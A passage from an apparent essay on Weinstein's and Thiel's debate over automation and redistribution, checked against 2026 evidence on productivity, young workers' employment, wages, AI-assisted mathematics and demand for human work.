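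Thiel's position was also softer than "growth first" suggests, since he said he was okay with doing the two in parallel. They would still have to agree on when a market has stopped functioning. Thiel would look at productivity, and Weinstein would ask whether the median worker can support a family. These measures lead to different conclusions in the office workers example.

Yang now argues for the opposite order to Thiel's, for political reasons. In a March 2026 episode of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, he discussed "universal high income", a larger payment that AI and robots would make possible. He doubted that the country could reach that without a major political realignment and thought a basic income "would probably have to come first".

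Thiel had his own political reason for wanting growth. Legislators make deals, and while the economy is growing they can give something to everybody. When growth stops, one group can gain only at another's expense, and Thiel, citing the 1930s, expects either violence or a "deformed" society. This is a strong argument for growth, but the deals work only if most people receive something. Weinstein feared growth that bypasses the median individual, which would leave legislators facing the same angry voters as no growth at all.

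### The coercion test

Weinstein also described a test, partly learned from Thiel, for judging appealing social ideas. The person applying it works out the least violence and coercion that could bring the idea about, then asks whether the idea is still attractive with that included. Thiel thinks communism fails because of the killing rather than the redistribution.

Weinstein didn't apply the test to hypersocialism. At a minimum, the plan needs a compulsory tax, penalties for not paying it, and officials who can withhold support from people who refuse to contribute. The Nordic countries already collect high taxes without political terror, so this much coercion seems tolerable.

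Taxing a small group of very rich people may take more force, because they can move. Weinstein expected the families with the largest fortunes to shelter their assets or even change countries, leaving dentists, orthodontists and accountants to pay. This is hard to reconcile with his trust, two years earlier, in billionaires' enlightened self-interest. Thiel was more pessimistic. He called using power to take from the powerful "almost self-contradictory" and thought it usually ended in fake redistribution. His example was California, which has become more Democratic and more unequal since 1977, although he acknowledged that this was only a correlation.

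As Weinstein states it, the test leaves out the coercion a society would need if it rejected hypersocialism. If most people can't earn a living and receive no support, the police have to protect the owners of the machines from them. Weinstein told Fridman that he feared authoritarian control for this reason. Hypersocialism passes the test more easily when this coercion is included in the comparison.

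### Productivity since 2019

Thiel's test now has seven more years of data. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), US labor productivity grew by 2.1% a year from late 2019 to the second quarter of 2026. The agency's latest annual figure, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is the same. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a faster annualized rate for the latest quarter, but quarterly rates are erratic.

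Output grew by 2.5% a year over the longer period, because hours worked also rose by 0.4% a year. That is below Thiel's 3%, although his figure was for GDP and these cover only nonfarm businesses. If hours keep growing by 0.4% a year, output growth would reach 3% with productivity growth of 2.6%.

Most of the growth came from outside manufacturing, contrary to what Thiel's example would suggest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that manufacturing productivity rose by only 0.4% a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2025. At a 20% share of the economy, that adds 0.08 points, so the rest of the economy must have improved by roughly 2.5% a year. Services as a whole were easier to improve than Thiel thought.

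AI seems to have contributed little to the pickup in productivity so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, conclude that the pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, as 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Productivity grew about 14% in total over that period. In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD sees no AI miracle in the figures.

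GDP is an even less reliable sign of automation. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how the economy would have performed without the data center boom. The construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment came from abroad. With the accompanying rise in share prices, the gain was about 0.6%, and unemployment was about 0.3 points lower. This growth came from spending on AI and would have occurred even if AI had replaced no workers. Furman left productivity gains out of the estimate and called the signs of them "debatable and not large". Thiel is still mostly right on the narrow point that automation does not yet show in the national figures.

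Even very capable machines may take time to change the economy. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that real-world use depends on more than capability. He doesn't expect a laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work, but he does expect jobs to change radically. His view fits Thiel's wish to see results rather than impressive machines.

Yet productivity growth may not stay weak. Furman told Yicai that some firms have become less productive for now because they employ people to work out how to use AI, while perhaps a tenth of firms have learned how and gained a lot. He thinks productivity growth will most likely rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, which would bring output growth very close to Thiel's threshold. A government that waited for proof in the productivity figures would start helping people some time after their wages had fallen.

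### Young workers

The best-known evidence on Weinstein's side concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They tracked the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

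Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed work is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them.

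Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%, with growth of 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The median individual therefore still has a job, as Thiel would expect. But the result supports Weinstein for people in their early twenties, who will soon need a job that can support a family.

It is uncertain how much of the gap AI has caused. Fortune (2026) reports that critics blamed interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and the pandemic. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when technology firms are excluded. However, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that national surveys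 show a smaller gap. They don't present the gap as a causal estimate of AI's effect.

Other researchers have found less evidence that AI affects employment, which favors Thiel. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no significant rise in the recent graduates' relative unemployment in the summer of 2026. The Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment in its October analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

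These findings can be consistent with the ADP gap. A graduate who becomes a waiter instead of a junior programmer isn't unemployed, so Fairlie and Wu's measure doesn't register the change. In the ADP data, that graduate counts toward the less exposed group instead of the exposed one, which widens the gap from both sides. The gap may therefore overstate job losses while still reflecting a move to worse jobs.

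*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, gives Weinstein some support. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations take longer to find new jobs, though they aren't leaving or losing their jobs any faster.

### Pay

Weinstein's argument depends most on wages, where the evidence conflicts. The ADP study finds that employers have adjusted by changing headcount and have left base pay largely alone. In contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, covers 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 and finds that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in those where people used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment.

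Weinstein did predict that jobs would survive at lower pay. But the paper finds the largest decline, 24.3%, among service workers and no significant effect on top earners. That pattern is surprising for a technology used so much in well-paid office work. Low-paid workers had also won unusually large raises during the labor shortage after the pandemic, and the end of those raises could look like an effect of AI.

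Labor's share of output is a broader measure and gives Weinstein firmer support. Workers received 52.9% of output as compensation in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. The decline started well before language models, so AI can't be the main cause, and the total includes executives' pay as well as the median worker's. But the decline does mean that pay has not kept up with output, and under Thiel's productivity test the same years would count as progress.

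## The argument after large language models

In October 2019 Weinstein still accepted that automation might never arrive. By June 28, 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he was telling Konstantin Kisin and Francis Foster, the comedians who host the podcast TRIGGERnometry, that "all hell's about to break loose". *Eric Weinstein’s Interview with TRIGGERnometry*, a listener's summary, partly quotes and partly outlines his side of the conversation.

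### AI complementarity

Weinstein called this period a "golden age of AI complementarity", in which a human and an AI together do better than either alone. A person writes prompts, a language model answers, and the two create something in dialogue. He expected this to give way quickly to a phase in which the AI says, "I can take it from here."

In 2025 he credited the idea to Malaney and compared the period to the years when teams of humans and computers played the best chess. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament for such teams, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs later became so strong that a human partner could usually add little.

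The partnership between human and AI can end even if the human gets no worse. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a human checker corrects half of the 20 mistakes but also makes 2% of the right answers wrong. Together they get 80 + 10 − 1.6 = 88.4 right, so the checker helps. If a better AI gets 99 right, the same checker corrects half a mistake on average but makes about two right answers wrong, which lowers the score from 99 to about 97.5. The checker does more harm than good once the AI is right more than about 96% of the time.

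Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, made a similar point about whole jobs on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2026. If machines do nine-tenths of a job very fast and very well, a person doing the last tenth may slow production or lower the quality of the finished product. A firm might then remove the person even if people do that task tolerably well.

Most offices haven't reached that stage, but complementarity may not save many of their jobs. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with 35 when he ran it. The ten would be more productive than ever, and the other 25 would need new jobs. This is Furman's untested judgment, and he says many of his former colleagues disliked it.

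### Growth obligations and the three routes

Weinstein told Kisin and Foster that neither capitalism nor communism is equipped for AI, although he still wanted a system based on markets. He based this partly on a theory of "embedded growth obligations", promises that an institution can keep only while growth continues. For about 25 years after the Second World War, growth was fast and widely spread, and people built institutions on the assumption that it would last.

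Universities are an example. If a professor trains ten doctoral students over a career and half of them want to be professors, the number of posts has to grow fivefold in a generation. When it doesn't, the university can admit that the promise has failed or keep recruiting students as if it hadn't. Weinstein thinks many institutions have chosen to pretend. On this account, the "gimmick economy" he described in 2016 has an origin older than software.

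The summary lists three ways the present model could break. One is a system without the growth obligations. Another is an economy based on ideas and measured by the ideas it produces per unit of energy. The third is to deregulate a small number of highly productive people and cultivate a culture of service, so that the wealth reaches others fairly. The new economic model took up less than six of the episode's 96 minutes, according to the timestamps on the show's own episode page, TRIGGERnometry's *Eric Weinstein*.

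Freeing a few productive people is still hypercapitalism. Hypersocialism has changed more, because the 2017 plan offered support based on need, whereas a culture of service is a custom among the rich. The phrase "culture of service" comes from the listener's outline, and Weinstein may have meant something firmer. Americans give about 2% of GDP to charity, much of it to churches, universities and hospitals, but in the earlier example of ten producers and ninety people who fall short, the ten had to give up 36% of their output.

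Dropping growth obligations also conflicts with the 2017 plan, which would create a new one. Support under the plan would depend on growth at the top, and Weinstein says postwar institutions couldn't keep promises of that kind. A government could avoid this by promising a fixed share of output instead of a fixed sum, but recipients would then bear the risk of a bad decade. The economy based on ideas has no unit for counting them. If AI produces many of the valuable ideas, such an economy would mainly reward whoever owns the AI.

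### Scripts and data

Two years later Weinstein explained more clearly how machines would take over the work. In The Diary Of CEO's *Jeffrey Epstein Was A Front! The Collapse Has Already Started!* (July 14, 2025), the host Steven Bartlett worries that AGI will disrupt jobs that depend on intelligence. Weinstein answers, "Which jobs require intelligence?" He argues that people use intelligence as a last resort and follow scripts for most of the day. As an example, he says that when Bartlett's assistant greeted him with "there he is, the man, the myth", he knew what the next two words would be.

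He therefore thinks it is a mistake to wait for AGI, because to learn a task, a machine needs only records of many people doing it. Software divides the records into tokens, small units that can represent pieces of text, images, music or proteins, and a model trains on them until it can produce similar material. Weinstein cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting how a chain of amino acids folds into a protein, as an example of what this can already do.

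The method works badly where records are scarce. Many species have some version of hemoglobin, so a model can learn from the variations, but an "orphan" protein has no known relatives to learn from. Weinstein had made the same point in 2023, when he said language models did poorly in advanced scientific subjects with fewer than 200 authors.

This is a better argument than the one about loops, but it depends on having the right kind of records. A model learns little about cancer from a million X-rays unless somebody has recorded which patients turned out to have it. The greeting is also weak evidence about work, because even if most sentences in a medical consultation are predictable, the patient is paying for the few that aren't.

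Weinstein named radiologists as some of the first people whose jobs AI would threaten. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, yet in 2025 American hospitals were still short of radiologists. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, explained to Patel how a job can remain after most of its tasks are automated. If automation makes a service cheaper and customers buy much more of it, employers may need more people for the remaining tasks.

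That condition is hard to meet. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the work on each scan, a hospital that employed ten radiologists needs only one for the same number of scans. It needs all ten only if doctors order ten times as many. If orders triple, seven of the ten jobs disappear. Imas doesn't assume that demand will rise enough, and says economists lack the data to know which services would see such a rise.

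Weinstein's claim that "every occupation that is named is over" goes too far. He applied it to dentists, radiologists, accountants and teachers, just after saying that he likes to tell people who are moving house that every city is over too. The exaggeration has a reasonable idea behind it, since an occupation usually has a name because many people do it in similar ways, and those people leave records that a model can learn from. But you can't tell from the name how much of the work is in those records, and dentists do most of their work with their hands.

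### One-off work after the Riemann hypothesis

In 2016 Weinstein thought people could still earn well from one-off work. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, is an extreme example of such work. Nobody had proved it, so no model could have trained on a successful proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude, the company's AI, and released on November 20, 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the people who work on Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of them had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had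 accepted the proof.

On September 8, OpenAI had also announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company put that result into Lean as well.

Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but he has said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). That is close to the handover Weinstein predicted in a 2023 interview, where he also suggested that an AI company might find a way to teach models to do what no one has done. His warning that year has held up better than what he expected in 2016.

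A defender of the old view can reply that the new proof belongs to number theory, which has an enormous literature. Rubinstein has compiled a census of the published results that the Lean proof uses. With this reply, the defender keeps the claim about scarce data but gives up the one about one-off work. Almost every new poem or company also belongs to a field with a long record, so if machines can do new work in a well-documented field, Weinstein's examples of safe work are vulnerable to automation.

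The stronger reply is that mathematics is checkable. Suppose an AI solves a problem once in every 10,000 attempts. With an automatic checker, a company can run 100,000 attempts, be almost certain of at least one success, and find it without anyone reading the failures. The successes can then serve as new training data, so a shortage of human examples matters much less. DeepMind's AlphaZero had already shown this in chess in 2017, when it learned the game from its rules by playing against itself, without studying human games.

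Founding a company offers no such shortcut. An attempt takes years and costs real money, and if it fails, the founder may never learn whether the cause was the idea or bad luck. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

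These first results suggest that the protected work is work nobody can check easily, whether or not it happens only once. The three researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve. A poem is an intermediate case, since readers disagree about quality but can say within minutes which of two poems they prefer.

The median individual displaced by automation will have trouble moving into work that is hard to check, because employers who can't easily tell good work from bad tend to hire people with a reputation, and beginners don't have one. Furman distinguishes between reproducing what the Council of Economic Advisers did, which AI could largely do, and working out what the Council should do next. He also worries about the people who learn by doing the first kind of work. If AI takes the junior jobs where people learn judgment, workplaces may become as bad at teaching it as Weinstein thinks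 schools are at teaching ingenuity.

### The preference for human work

Weinstein told Bartlett that some work will remain because people care that a human does it. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest chess player of his time, has said that his phone can beat him easily. Fans still want to watch Carlsen play Viswanathan Anand, while only AI experts care about the programs that would beat them both.

Imas calls this kind of work the relational sector, meaning goods and services that are worth more because a human took part. He described to Patel an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print that they believed was made by either an artist or an AI. When the print was the only copy, people offered much more for the artist's version. Offers for the artist's print were much lower when there were 500 copies, but offers for the AI's print did not change with the number of copies. Buyers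 seem to have valued a connection with one artist, which copying weakened.

Chess is therefore a discouraging model for ordinary workers. Millions of people can watch the same two players, so even a strong preference for human chess supports very few careers. Imas thinks performers are the wrong comparison and uses a doctor instead. AI might fill in the insurance forms and phone the pharmacies while the doctor sits with the patient and explains the diagnosis. A doctor can do that for only one patient at a time, so a preference for human doctors would support far more jobs than one for human grandmasters.

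Trammell doubts that such work will take up much of the economy. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago who predicts that once machines supply all the yogurt, yurts and transport anyone could want, people will spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many new things to buy, and the share they spent on singers stayed negligible. Trammell expects something similar in future, though he says it could go either way.

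Spending a smaller share of income on human work doesn't have to mean lower pay. If total income rises from 100 to 1,000 while that share falls from 60% to 12%, the amount workers receive doubles from 60 to 120. But people who couldn't do relational work such as singing used to have other options, because machines needed people to build and run them. Trammell says that even in American computers and electronics, labor still accounts for about half the value once the whole supply chain is counted. If machines take over the supply chain too, relational work will have to employ nearly everyone.

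It would also depend heavily on what the rich do with their money. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. If robots can build the next data center, the money its owners reinvest no longer pays anyone's wages. Imas replied that returns on capital may eventually fall, which would give the rich more reason to spend. He also acknowledged that nobody has measured how much extra people would pay to keep a human involved in most jobs.

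Weinstein also saw the law as protection against automation. He said American courts wouldn't accept AI lawyers "for quite some time", because juries and judges are written into the country's founding documents. Imas adds that clients want someone who can take responsibility for the work. But a rule that a human lawyer must sign a contract wouldn't protect the jobs of the other lawyers who help draft it. Trammell calls professional licensing "transitional" and expects more efficient systems to displace it. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to shape how AI spreads, but they cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of protecting the status quo at the expense of progress.

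### From a proposal to career advice

Weinstein's diagnosis changed less between 2016 and 2025 than his remedy did.

| Point | 2016 to 2019 | 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work at risk | Repetitive work at every level of pay | The same, along with much everyday talk |
| How machines take it over | Loops in software, and deep learning | Training on any large set of records |
| Need for AGI | None | None |
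| Education | Schools teach repetition | The same |
| Work left for people | One-off work, which should pay well | A "tiny number of things" that are rare, human by preference or protected by law |
| Timing | Uncertain | "The tsunami of a lifetime is coming" |
| Remedy | Hypercapitalism joined to hypersocialism | Three routes in 2023, career advice in 2025 |

No interview found from 2024 to 2026 has Weinstein repeating his paired proposal of hypercapitalism and hypersocialism by name, though the greater urgency seems to call for a more detailed plan. It is unclear whether he still holds the proposal. When the conversation on The Diary Of A CEO turned to what people should do about AI, Bartlett asked Weinstein what career advice he would give his children, and he answered as a parent.

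Weinstein had told his son to do the most difficult technical work he could and to be ready to use that ability in unexpected ways. His daughter was taking similar analytical skills into the law. His advice to everyone else was to "get your board in the water and prepare to paddle", which meant being flexible, getting good at several things and learning to think across disciplines. He admitted he had no idea what work would be left.

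The events of 2026 have made the first piece of advice look riskier. Difficulty didn't protect the Riemann hypothesis, and in technical subjects a computer can often check the answer. The second piece, about using the ability in other ways, may turn out to be worth more.

Advice of this kind also can't help everyone at once. If 100 people compete for ten good positions and all of them become more flexible, there are still ten positions unless their new skills create more. Weinstein partly conceded this when he said that "somebody's going to come out on top". He added that it isn't healthy for everyone to try to be world class, and that "you should be able to just have a life". People whose work no longer pays enough would need another source of income to do that, which hypersocialism was meant to provide.
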